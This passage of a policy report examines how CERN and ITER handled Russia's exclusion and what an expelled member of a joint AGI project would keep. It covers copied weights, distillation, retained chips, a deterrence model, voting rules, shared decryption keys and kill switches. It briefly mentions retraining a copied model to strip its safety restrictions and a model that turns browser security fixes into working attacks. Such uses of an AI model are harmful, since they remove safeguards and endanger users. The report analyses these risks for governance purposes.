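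CERN therefore kept some of Russia's most useful people while ending cooperation with the institutes that had trained them. Others had reasons to stay in Russia. Fedor Ratnikov, a 61-year-old physicist at a Moscow university, told Swissinfo that his mother needed him and that he would probably retire if anyone pushed him into military research.

About 100 doctoral students also had to leave. CERN let them use its data for another year to finish their theses, and scientists who returned to Russian institutes could still appear as authors on its papers for a year. The experiments had stopped printing the names of Russian institutes on author lists in spring 2023.

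### The Dubna exception

The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) is in Dubna, a town north of Moscow, and has 16 member countries, mostly in eastern Europe and Asia. It has its own agreement with CERN, which the CERN Council decided in June 2024 not to end. The agreement renews for five years at a time, so it should now last until January 2030. JINR has since said that 180 of its employees work with CERN.

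The exception is narrow. Gianotti confirmed in *News from the June 2024 CERN Council Session* that the restrictions CERN imposed on JINR in March 2022 would stay in place. Only scientists who were already involved can take part, and they cannot start new joint projects.

Supporters of the exception say that JINR is an international organisation like CERN and not a Russian institute. Hannes Jung, a retired German physicist who co-founded the Science4Peace Forum, values it as a channel that both sides could use after the war. Sasha Glazov, a physicist in Hamburg who comes from Dubna, thinks the restrictions are already too tight. He told Physics Today that young Russians who cannot get to CERN may go to Asia or do work that helps the Russian military.

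Opponents say that JINR is international mainly in name. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist at CERN, points out that Russia provides nearly 80% of JINR's budget and 93% of its employees. JINR also works with at least 78 Russian institutes that are under foreign sanctions for helping the military. A week before the vote, President Putin visited Dubna and praised its importance to national security. Borys Grynyov, Ukraine's delegate to the Council, says that some of JINR's research has military uses, according to Swissinfo's *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia*. He had also warned in The Times that JINR gave Russian spies a back door to new science.

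The warning about spies is the weaker objection because CERN publishes its findings, although visitors can learn skills in electronics and magnets that papers don't fully convey. The complaint about consistency is harder to answer. In its 2022 resolution on Dubna, CERN itself acknowledged that JINR had close ties to the Russian government and got most of its money from the state. A CERN spokesman called the remaining relations symbolic, but the collaboration involves 180 people.

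The agreement with JINR seems to have survived because of the voting rule. Thirteen of CERN's 23 members voted to end it, three short of the two-thirds they needed, according to Meduza's *Concerning CERN*, first published in the science outlet T-invariant. Swissinfo found that only Hungary clearly opposed ending it and that many others abstained. Because the agreement renewed automatically, abstaining had the same effect as voting to keep it. If renewal had required a Council vote, those abstentions would probably have ended the agreement.

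Mikhail Kovalchuk, who is close to Putin, heads the Kurchatov Institute, a large state nuclear research centre. He forbade his staff to take posts at Dubna as a way of returning to CERN, and called the break with CERN a "gift" because it would bring Russian specialists home.

### What Russian physics lost

CERN's founding convention requires it to publish its results or make them generally available, so Russian physicists can still read every paper from the collider. They also keep what they learned while helping to build it. But they have lost access to the machine and its new data, and the chance to help choose and design the next experiments. Russia has nothing comparable, and Glazov calls the experiments available there "less interesting".

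These losses will probably grow with time. A physicist who left in 2024 knows the old detectors well but will not have worked on the upgraded ones, and today's Russian students may never work on either. Britain, by contrast, left the Manhattan Project knowing how to design a bomb and needed only the factories. In particle physics, reading about a discovery does not help anyone make the next one without a collider, so CERN could exclude Russia effectively while keeping nothing secret. A joint AI project modelled on CERN might not have that option.

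There is no sign that the exclusion influenced the war. Russia's foreign ministry called the decision "politically motivated and absolutely unacceptable", according to World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow* (2024). The physicist Andrei Rostovtsev argues that the exclusion helped Putin, who can cite it as proof that Russia's neighbours are its enemies. Jung adds that the money Russia saves will go to the war, but 2.3 million francs a year is too little to make a difference to a war of that size. Jung's concern that unemployed physicists will turn to weapons research is more serious, though nobody has counted how many have done so.

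Many supporters of the break objected to working with institutes that had publicly endorsed the invasion, and did not expect the break to change Russian policy. Gerson Sher, who spent decades promoting American scientific cooperation with the Soviet Union and then Russia, told Physics Today that the Cold War was a poor precedent because this was "a hot war", and that relationships would resume once the war ended.

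### Why ITER kept Russia

ITER is an experimental reactor under construction in southern France. It is meant to show that nuclear fusion, the process that powers the sun, can work as a source of energy. Its seven members are China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United States and Euratom, the EU's atomic energy community. Russia has a 9.1% share and, unlike at CERN, is a full member with a vote.

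The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), in the Official Journal of the European Union, has no clause on suspending or expelling a member. Any member except Euratom, the host, may withdraw after the first ten years, but it must still pay its share of the construction cost. All members must consent to end the agreement and must ratify any amendment, so Russia could veto a new expulsion clause. The agreement runs for 35 years, until 2042, so the members cannot wait for it to expire.

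| | Russian institutes at CERN | JINR at CERN | Russia at ITER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Partners under a cooperation agreement | Partner under a separate agreement | Full member |
| Length of agreement | Five years, with automatic renewal | Five years, with automatic renewal | 35 years |
| Votes needed to end it | Two-thirds of CERN's members | Two-thirds of CERN's members | All seven ITER members |
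| Does Russia have a vote? | No | No | Yes |
| Outcome | Ended in November 2024 | Renewed in January 2025 | Russia remains |

Russia could still use much of ITER's technology if it left the project. Members must grant one another irrevocable, royalty-free licences to use the technology they develop for ITER in publicly funded fusion research, and a member that withdraws keeps the rights it already has.

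In 2025 the EU's energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, told members of the European Parliament that a state can leave ITER only by its own choice, according to Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions*. Teodorescu Måwe, one of the members who had raised the issue, said in *Russia’s involvement in ITER* (2025) that excluding one party would also endanger the whole project.

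ITER's members supply most of the reactor as finished parts instead of giving cash. Russia alone was responsible for one of the six large ring-shaped magnets that help hold the fuel in place, for the central dome of the reactor's exhaust system, and for the switchgear, busbars and resistors that feed and protect the magnets. Russia also makes panels for the inner wall and gyrotrons, the microwave generators that heat the fuel, but other members make these too.

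Other countries could presumably learn to make the Russian parts, as they did with Turkey's parts for the F-35, but this would take time and money, and ITER is already late and over budget. Rostovtsev told Swissinfo that CERN already had the equipment Russia had built for it, while ITER was still waiting for much of its own, and he thinks this explains the difference between the two projects. That is probably part of the explanation, but Russia's veto would have been an obstacle even if Russia had already delivered everything.

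Cooperation at ITER has since deepened. On 4 June 2026 its director-general signed an agreement in St Petersburg with Kovalchuk, who represented the Kurchatov Institute, to conduct joint research, train young scientists and jointly supervise doctoral students (ITER, 2026). In July Russia's science minister toured the site in France with a delegation that included the director of JINR (ITER, 2026).

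## What an expelled member of a joint AGI project would keep

A joint AGI project would have more reason than CERN to worry about what a departing member took with it. Its most valuable products would be files and know-how, and a member could leave with copies of the files and the knowledge of how to use them. The damage would depend on how much the state could do with both without the project's computers, and for how long.

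### What expulsion could recover

Model weights are the most obvious concern. They are a large file, and a copy works as well as the original. Expelling a member would not recover its copy, and if its government promised to delete it, the other members could not be sure there wasn't a second one. The project could use technical protection to stop any member from holding a usable copy. If that failed, an expelled member could run the model on its own chips and retrain it to remove safety restrictions. But the copy would not improve by itself, and the project would send no new versions.

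Training methods are harder to copy than a file but just as hard to take back. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives two examples of outsiders reproducing an advance. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other developers followed within months. Engineers who had worked on the original would presumably be faster.

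An expelled member would still need computing power. A new training run might take three months even for a developer that knew exactly what to do, and most developers don't. Epoch AI points out that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now also called Z.AI) spend much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, even though they can learn from what other companies have done.

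Code and training data are also easy to copy. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with taking AI trade secrets and passing them to two companies in China, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) recalls. Punishing the engineer does not undo the sharing. A member's engineers might not have to steal the code, because they would need access to it to do their jobs. They might have to rewrite some of it for different chips, but they could use the data immediately.

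The project could keep some of the expelled member's staff. CERN kept about 90 scientists from Russian institutes when they found posts elsewhere, and an AI project could offer better pay. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, after adjusting for purchasing power. It guesses that this is partly why most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. But some engineers would go home for their families or out of loyalty, and a few could teach many others.

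An expelled member would probably keep the chips and data centres on its soil. Its government could send in the police to seize them, and the project would have no force to stop them. China similarly kept the unfinished uranium plant at Lanzhou when Soviet engineers left. Seized chips could run for years, though the state might struggle to buy spare parts or the next generation of chips. Computing power in other countries is the one major asset that the member would lose completely, because the project could close its accounts.

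### Saved outputs and distillation

A member would also keep the answers that the project's models had given it. It could use them for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one and does not require the stronger model's weights. Epoch AI estimates that distilling DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, takes around 4 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word). If 100,000 civil servants each received 2,000 tokens a day from the project's model, their government could save that much in 20 days. Answers from ordinary office work would make poor training material, but a government that expected to be expelled could ask questions that produced better material.

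Distillation transfers only part of a model's ability. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the computing power a developer needs severalfold, but less than tenfold. Distilled models may also do better on popular tests than in general use. A developer typically still needs large-scale trial-and-error training to get strong reasoning across many tasks.

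The American government considers distillation central to China's AI progress. In a September 2026 advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies write that distillation shortened the companies' development times and cut their costs, and that it was the "core—not merely a supplement" of their strategy.

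According to the advisory, the companies got round geographic restrictions by sending requests through a grey market of proxies. They saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. An expelled member might keep collecting outputs in the same way if the project sold access to its models. The agencies suggest that developers secretly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that some ordinary customers would then get worse answers without knowing it. The article also points out that the agencies say only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, not that it directed them.

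China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson calls distillation a common and neutral technique, says that some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatens countermeasures if the United States acts against Chinese firms. The two governments partly agree about the technique, since the advisory also accepts that distillation is legitimate in research and objects to the scale and the evasion.

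It is less clear how much the Chinese companies gained. According to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026), one allegation is that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* argues that distillation contributed at most relatively little to K3, and credits Moonshot's work on data, algorithms and training.

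Z.AI seems to have depended more on distillation. The company missed its planned November release of a new flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If that is right, the outputs Z.AI had already saved were not enough, and it needed a continuing supply of new ones. An expelled member could also find that its saved outputs are not enough.

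The project probably could not recover saved outputs in court. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global that neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation in a way that would let a company sue over it. The members could write a definition into their founding treaty, but the treaty would no longer bind an expelled state.

### How fast the knowledge dates

We can estimate how quickly AI knowledge loses value by measuring how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind the best closed models, whose developers don't release the weights. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several estimates of this lag. *How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks, or standard tests. Eight of these are private, so developers cannot train their models on the questions.

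| What the estimate covers | Source | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, October 2025 | Epoch AI | About 3 months |
| General ability, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Furniture assembly, September 2026 | Epoch AI | About 7 months |
| Cyber capabilities, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |
| Public benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 4 to 6 months |
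| Private benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 8 to 10 months |

A member might copy the world's best model on the day it was expelled. If these lags held, anyone could download an equally good model within about three to ten months, and the copy would then give the member little that other states lacked. Meanwhile, the project would have developed better models. According to Epoch AI, a four-month lag in early 2026 meant a difference about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

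These figures come from a world in which many companies compete and some publish their weights. A joint AGI project is meant to replace that race. If it did, there might be no open-weight model close behind the project's, and a stolen copy would stay valuable for longer.

The lags also measure only how long ago the leaders were at the laggard's present level. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes this from how long the laggard will need to reach the leaders' present level. The second gap matters more to an expelled member, and it depends heavily on chips.

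Chinese developers are now losing access to computing power. Many had been using advanced American chips in overseas data centres, but since 19 November 2026 a US rule has required licences for supplying them with large amounts of such computing power. People familiar with Moonshot's plans told The Business Times that the company usually releases a major model every six months, and that the interval could stretch to a year or longer if it lost all its overseas computing. Z.AI's delayed model could slip into 2027 for the same reason. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag behind competitors at up to nine months.

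If Moonshot's estimate is a rough guide, an expelled member would keep its engineers, methods and code but make progress at half the speed or less. The estimate comes from unnamed people and concerns a complete cut-off that had not happened, so it could easily be wrong. But it is consistent with other evidence. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and Epoch AI doubts that copying methods and distilling models can fully make up for a gap of that size.

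Chinese companies have sometimes caught up faster than Americans expected. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best American ones on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Most benchmarks do not test hacking, so this does not prove Amodei wrong, and Epoch AI's October estimate for cyber capabilities falls within his range. Lawfare reports that DeepSeek has said its V4 model trails the best by about three to six months.

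Shortages can also push engineers to use computing power more efficiently. In late November the Chinese company Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model. The company says GLM-5.4 performs as well as models up to four times that size. But China has its own chip makers and a very large number of engineers. A smaller country that had relied on the project for most of its computing would probably fall behind much faster.

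### If AI speeds up AI research

The case for expulsion is weaker if a few months can determine who controls AGI. Leading developers can use their best models to speed up their research, and Epoch AI expects this speedup to become much larger in the next few years. Developers with more chips can run more AI researchers, so they could pull further ahead even if their share of the world's chips stayed the same.

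This would help a project that kept most of the computing power, because an expelled member's knowledge would go out of date even sooner. But a member that left with a model able to do AI research and had a large data centre on its own soil could set the model to work on improving itself. The others would then have turned a troublesome partner into a separate AGI project that they could not inspect. If the joint project was only a few months ahead, its members might feel pressure to skip safety tests to stay in front.

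One stolen model might also be enough to do serious harm, even if it was no longer the best. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.AI, could turn public security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, and the attacks required only one click from the victim. GLM-5.3 was then six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. A copied model can therefore lose most of its value in a race but remain useful to an attacker, at least until defenders have better tools.

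### When a threat of expulsion would deter

A simple model shows how retained knowledge can undermine the threat of expulsion. It is only illustrative, and the numbers are invented.

Let V be the value of membership to a state, and s the share of that value it could reproduce alone. Expulsion would then cost it (1 − s)V. If g is what it would gain from misconduct and p is the chance that the others would respond by expelling it, the threat deters the state when

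g < p(1 − s)V.

The other members also have to want to carry out the threat. Let h be the harm of keeping the offender, c the cost of the disruption when it leaves, and R the harm that a rival able to reproduce everything would do. They will expel it only if

h > c + sR.

With V = 100, g = 20, p = 0.5, h = 30, c = 10 and R = 50, the first condition becomes 20 < 50(1 − s), so expulsion deters only if s is below 0.6. The second becomes 30 > 10 + 50s, so the other members will act only if s is below 0.4.

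| Share the member can reproduce (s) | Its expected loss if p is 0.5 | Cost to the others of expelling it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40 | 20 | The others would expel it, and the threat deters |
| 0.5 | 25 | 35 | The loss would be enough to deter, but the others would not act |
| 0.7 | 15 | 45 | The loss is too small, and the others would not act |

When s is between 0.4 and 0.6, expulsion would hurt the member enough to deter it, but it would hurt the others more than keeping the member would. If the member knows this, it will treat p as zero, and the threat will have no effect. With these numbers, the member's expected loss falls abruptly from about 30 to zero as s rises past 0.4.

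Promising a firmer response would not solve this, because raising p to 1 would move the first limit from 0.6 to 0.8, but the other members would still refuse to act when s was above 0.4. Reducing the disruption would help more. If they had spare suppliers and c fell to 5, they would act when s was as high as 0.5. If the offender made chips that nobody else could make and c rose to 30, they would not expel it even if it had learned nothing. If AI-assisted research made a rival so dangerous that R was 200, they would act only when s was below 0.1.

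In practice, s would probably rise while the member stayed and learned, so governments that put off a decision could act too late. A government planning to misbehave could deliberately raise s by copying files and building data centres. After expulsion, s would fall as the member's knowledge became outdated, unless it had enough chips to keep up.

The other members would also find it hard to estimate. Britain in 1946, for example, had a bomb design but no plants, and it is not obvious what single number would describe that position. The members would not all agree on h and R either. If they needed unanimity, the government most afraid of creating a rival would decide.

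### An experiment on expulsion

*Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment* (Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman, 2005) tested whether people cooperate more when their group can expel them. The 128 participants, all Brown University undergraduates, played on computers in groups of 16 and could not talk to one another. In each of 15 rounds, everyone received 10 experimental dollars, worth about 35 real cents, and divided them between a private account and a group account. Each dollar in the group account paid 20 cents to every member, or $3.20 in total. The group earned most if everyone contributed everything, but each person lost 80 cents on every dollar they contributed.

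In the version with expulsion, members could see what each person had contributed and could vote to expel people after every round except the last. If at least half the group voted against someone, that person spent the remaining rounds in a second group. Each person who had voted for the expulsion paid 25 experimental cents, about one real cent.

The threat of expulsion greatly increased contributions. Without it, contributions began at 67% of the money and fell to 8% by the last round. When the same people then played with expulsion, they began at 83% and reached almost 98% in round 12. Other groups played the expulsion version twice, and in the second game every remaining member contributed everything from round 10 to round 13. Groups expelled fewer than three people per game on average, always the lowest contributor or one of the lowest. People who received some votes, but too few to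 be expelled, usually contributed more afterwards.

Expelled players received only 5 experimental dollars a round and could no longer vote. There were never enough of them to make their own group account profitable, so most soon stopped contributing and earned about 5 dollars a round. In a main group of 14 that contributed everything, each member earned 28. The share of membership's value that an expelled player could reproduce, s, was therefore about 0.18. Expelled players also had no way to compete with the people who had expelled them, so R was zero.

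The experiment therefore supports the idea that expulsion can deter when s is low and expelled members cannot become rivals. It does not test the case that matters most for a joint AGI project, in which expelled members could leave with most of their income and then take some of everyone else's.

If all the players had cared only about money, and had known this about each other, nobody would have voted to expel anyone. No vote follows the last round, so a selfish player would contribute nothing in it, whoever was in the group. Paying to expel someone after round 14 would therefore be pointless, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. The students voted to expel people anyway, and Cinyabuguma and colleagues conclude that some people will pay to punish those who don't contribute, and that this makes the threat of expulsion believable.

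Governments can get angry too, and the Council of Europe expelled Russia even though suspension had already removed it from the meetings. But a student paid one cent per vote and lost, on average, about four cents in contributions for each remaining round. Governments might be much less willing to act on their anger if doing so led to a rival AGI project.

The timing of the threat also matters. In *Cooperation limitations under a one-time threat of expulsion and punishment* (Lowen and Schmitt, 2013), players could vote on removing others only once, after round 5 of 15. In one version, players also voted after round 10 on whether to punish those who remained, and this second threat raised contributions in the rounds before that vote.

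In the 2005 experiment, contributions fell sharply in round 15, when players could no longer be expelled. Cinyabuguma and colleagues suggest that the players had relied so much on the threat of expulsion that they never learned to trust one another. Members of a joint AGI project could similarly contribute less once it had built a model so capable that they expected to gain little more by staying, especially if they already had copies of it.

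## Voting rules and technical locks for expelling a member of a joint AGI project

To credibly threaten expulsion, the members of a joint AGI project need a voting rule that allows it and a way to enforce the result. The philosopher William MacAskill set out an unusually concrete plan, "Intelsat for AGI", in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026). The note was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI. The original Intelsat was an organisation that governments founded in 1964 to own a worldwide system of communications satellites.

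MacAskill calls the note "work-in-progress" and does not plan to take it further. In a footnote to the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he says he has become more hesitant about such a project since first writing about it. He is sure many of the specifics are wrong, but gives them so others can criticise them.

The plan has nine founding members. Five are close intelligence allies (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and the other four are essential to making advanced chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). More countries, including China, and large companies could buy in later. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and members would agree not to train the most advanced models outside the project.

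### A treaty with no expulsion clause

MacAskill's appendix contains a plain-English draft treaty that lists nine "major decisions" requiring two-thirds of the votes. They include refusing an applicant that is willing to pay and obey the rules, judging whether a non-member is "in good standing", amending the treaty, and enforcing the project's agreements. Expelling a member is not on the list. One sentence mentions "members that are not in good standing", but it is in the part about non-members and is probably a slip.

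A majority could still try to expel a member by arguing that expulsion is a form of enforcement, or by amending the treaty to add an expulsion clause. At ITER, the fusion project, Russia can veto such an amendment because every member must ratify it. MacAskill's draft requires only two-thirds of the votes, so the other members could add the clause after falling out with the state they want to expel. That state would have good reason to call the procedure unfair, so it would be better to agree on the rules before anyone knows which member they will be used against.

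The draft treaty is also temporary. Members would have to replace it with a permanent arrangement by 2045 or within five years of developing AGI, whichever came first. They could leave an unwanted state out of the new agreement, as the F-35 partners reportedly did with Turkey, but five years after AGI would probably be far too late to do so.

### How Intelsat treated a defaulting member

MacAskill drew heavily on Intelsat, whose founders provided for removing a member, although they avoided the word "expulsion". The agreement they signed in 1964, published in the UK Treaty Series as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), allowed removal only for non-payment. A member three months behind on payments lost its rights automatically. After another three months, the governing committee could decide that the state was "deemed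 to have withdrawn".

Members of Intelsat's committee had votes in proportion to their expected use of the satellites, which gave the United States about 60%. Removing a member required the votes of the largest member plus another 12.5 percentage points. Hadshar (2025) notes in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* that Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so the Americans also needed some European support. The Europeans could not remove anyone if the Americans objected.

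The members had promised to negotiate permanent rules later. An outline in *Statements of Committee II of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969) has a heading for "Involuntary Withdrawal", which covers non-compliance as well as non-payment. The final agreement of 1971, printed in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), includes both grounds.

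Article XVI of the 1971 agreement allowed the Assembly of Parties, in which each state had one vote, to remove a state that had failed to comply with "any obligation" under the agreement. The Assembly first had to consider the state's reply, a safeguard that the Council of Europe's procedure lacks. Removal then required a two-thirds majority of the states present and voting, and took effect immediately. The accused state could also vote, but its one vote would seldom change the result under this rule.

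The United States therefore lost its special protection. It could still cast up to 40% of the votes on the system's governing board, but it had only one vote on membership. Legally, two-thirds of the other members could have expelled the United States, even though it had started the organisation.

Two of Intelsat's other rules would suit an AGI project. A state that gave notice of withdrawal immediately lost its seat and vote, so it could not obstruct the others during the three months or more before it formally left. A state that the Assembly removed still had to pay its share of contracts the organisation had already approved.

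However, the clause applied only to obligations under the satellite agreement. Members promised to use their rights in line with the preamble, which mentions "world peace and understanding", but a government could have invaded a neighbour or abolished elections without obviously breaking that promise. An AGI treaty would have to name such conduct if members wanted to expel a state for it.

### Who could outvote whom

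MacAskill's plan gives countries votes in proportion to their equity in the project. The United States has 52% and the eight other founders have 15% between them. The plan reserves 10% for countries in good standing and offers the remaining 23% to later investors. Companies and individuals can buy some of that 23%, but their shares carry no votes.

If all the other shareholders could vote and agreed, they would have 48% of the vote, too little to remove the United States by a two-thirds or even a simple majority. They could not remove any other shareholder without US consent either.

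It is less obvious how much help the United States would need to expel another founder. If the eight split their 15% equally, each has just under 1.9%. The answer then depends on which of the remaining shares carry votes:

| Shares that carry votes | United States alone | United States and seven founders, against the eighth | Everyone except the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 52% | 65.1% | 48% |
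| Those of the founders, plus the reserved 10% | 67.5% | 84.6% | 32.5% |
| Those of the founders only | 77.6% | 97.2% | 22.4% |

If all the equity votes, the United States and seven allies fall just short of two-thirds and need a little support from later members. But if nobody has yet bought the 23%, or companies and individuals have bought all of it, the United States passes two-thirds by itself. This could well be the case at the start, because MacAskill wants to sell those shares in stages. The founders might even be the only voters, because the plan gives seats on the board of governors to countries with more than 1% of the investment, and the countries that share the reserved 10% would get it without investing.

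The summary at the start of Forethought's note includes a safeguard against this, which requires major decisions to have the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members as well as two-thirds of the votes. The United States would then need the support of five other founders, and any four founders could block an expulsion. The draft treaty omits this condition, and restoring it would protect the smaller founders far more than a few extra points of equity would.

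Barring a small founder from voting on its own expulsion would make almost no difference, although such a bar matters a lot when the decision must be unanimous. Without the accused's shares in the total, the United States and the other seven founders would have 66.4%, still slightly too little. The number of founders required would also stay at six, because two-thirds of the remaining eight rounds up to six.

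Under the same rule, the other members could expel even the United States, using 32 of their combined 48 points. MacAskill gives the United States a majority because he doubts that it would join otherwise, so it seems very unlikely to accept this rule.

### Sharing the key to the weights

MacAskill relies on technical locks to restrain the United States because voting cannot. If feasible, the project would encrypt the model weights and split the decryption key among the nine founders, six of whom would have to combine their shares to unlock the weights.

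One way to do this is Shamir's Secret Sharing, which Forethought mentions in a footnote. In the simplest case, any two shares are enough to recover the key. A computer draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the key, and gives each founder a different point on the line. Infinitely many lines pass through one point, so a founder with a single share learns nothing about the key. Two founders can draw the line through their points and read off the key. To require six shares, the computer uses a more complicated curve that takes six points to determine, so five founders together would still know nothing about the key.

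Expelling a founder does not cancel its share. The number on its computer is as good as it was the day before, and the remaining members cannot make it forget. Until they change the key, each removal leaves fewer shares inside the project and more outside it:

| Founders expelled | Shares still held by members | Members needed to unlock the weights | Members whose shares the expelled states would need |
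|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | All 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | Impossible without an expelled state | 2 |

After three expulsions, any one of the remaining founders could keep the weights locked. After four, the project could not unlock them without help from a state it had expelled.

To avoid this, six founders would have to combine their shares, decrypt the weights, encrypt them under a new key and divide that key among the remaining states. They would also have to destroy every copy encrypted under the old key, because six old shares would still decrypt it. An expelled state that already had an encrypted copy could decrypt it if it stole or bought enough old shares.

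Changing the key requires the cooperation of six founders, so the voting rule should match the technical lock. Under the summary's version, any successful vote to expel has the support of six founders. Under the draft treaty, the United States might win the vote alone but be unable to change the key.

Encryption protects weights only while they are in storage. A computer has to decrypt them to run the model, so the weights of a model that serves customers day and night stay decrypted. Somebody with enough control of the machines could copy them without using any key shares. Once a member has a decrypted copy, changing the keys will not stop the member from using it.

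### Kill switches and where the data centres stand

MacAskill would also fit the project's data centres with kill switches that the leaders of every founding country can use, in case the United States takes over the data centres after the project has created AGI. The same switches would let the remaining members turn off a data centre in a country they had expelled.

The switches could also help a government that was about to be expelled. If each founder could use them alone, the accused government could threaten to shut down the whole project unless the others dropped the case. To prevent this, the members would have to remove its access at the moment of the vote or require several founders to act together to use the switches.

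MacAskill suspects that the United States would not accept shared kill switches. Forethought describes a milder version, suggested by the researcher Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy its own if the others break the agreement. This would let a founder withdraw its contribution from a project that had turned against it. It would not help the others expel a member, because only the expelled government could destroy the chips in its country, and it would want to keep them.

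A remote switch may also fail because the host government controls the building and could cut the data centre's outside connections before the signal arrived. Some researchers therefore want states to hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that they can stop it by withholding a key. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes this idea but assumes that states will not have it, which leaves damage to their reputation as the main reason to comply. If chips needed fresh permission every few days to keep working, cutting the connection would stop them within days. To keep them running, the host's engineers would have to defeat the mechanism inside the chips, and nobody can be sure how long that would take a determined state.

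The location of the chips matters even if the switches work, because the project loses the use of any chips it turns off. MacAskill would put half of the project's computing power in the United States. If the eight other founders split the rest equally, each would host about 6%, which the project could do without. But the draft treaty would also allow one country to host the entire other half, and expelling that country would be almost as disruptive as expelling the United States.

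*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single high-security facility in a neutral place, perhaps a country like Singapore. No member except the host could then seize the machines. Scientists would work in separate compartments, and the consortium would check research before sharing it even with its own member states. An expelled member would leave with less than under MacAskill's arrangement, much as Turkey left the F-35 programme without the source code. But the members would depend heavily on the host staying neutral.

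### Losing chips, models and trade

After an expulsion, the other members could cut off the expelled country in stages, because MacAskill's plan has three levels of access. Members can buy the most advanced chips. Non-members in good standing have no right to buy them, but can pay to use some of the project's models, trade in products developed with AI and receive a fraction of the profits. Countries not in good standing lose all AI-related trade.

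A country is in good standing if it has demonstrably not trained a model with more than 10²⁷ calculations without permission, and has not launched cyber attacks or taken other aggressive action against members. The project could change the 10²⁷ limit. A country does not have to be a democracy to be in good standing, so a founder expelled for jailing its opposition would lose its vote and its chips but could keep using the project's models as long as it did not start a rival project or attack a member.

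Letting an expelled government keep some access gives it a reason to behave. The treaty would no longer bind it, but it would lose that access unless it showed that it was not training large models.

The threat to cut off chips depends on the countries that make chips and chipmaking equipment. Hadshar describes TSMC in Taiwan, which makes advanced chips, and ASML in the Netherlands, which makes the equipment, as currently irreplaceable. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join, though Taiwan could become an ordinary member. The Netherlands is a founder with under 2% of the votes, but it would be very hard to expel because the other members would lose their source of equipment.

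### How other plans deal with departures

Under the MAGIC proposal, member states would apply export controls on AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to countries that had not joined and to "non-compliant signatory countries". This would sideline a member that broke the rules without requiring a decision on its membership. The consortium's scientists would also have to sign agreements not to work on similar projects after they left. Those agreements would probably fail if a member were expelled, because its government could refuse to enforce them or order its scientists to break them.

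*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that mid-sized economies pool their chips, researchers and data without the United States or China, and cites CERN and Airbus as precedents. No member would dominate this group as the United States dominates MacAskill's, so a vote could plausibly remove any of them. But expulsion would hurt a member less, because it could buy access to American or Chinese models instead, and those might be better than the group's. The group's potential members have a small share of the world's computing power. In October 2025, the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while the United States had 1,079,000.

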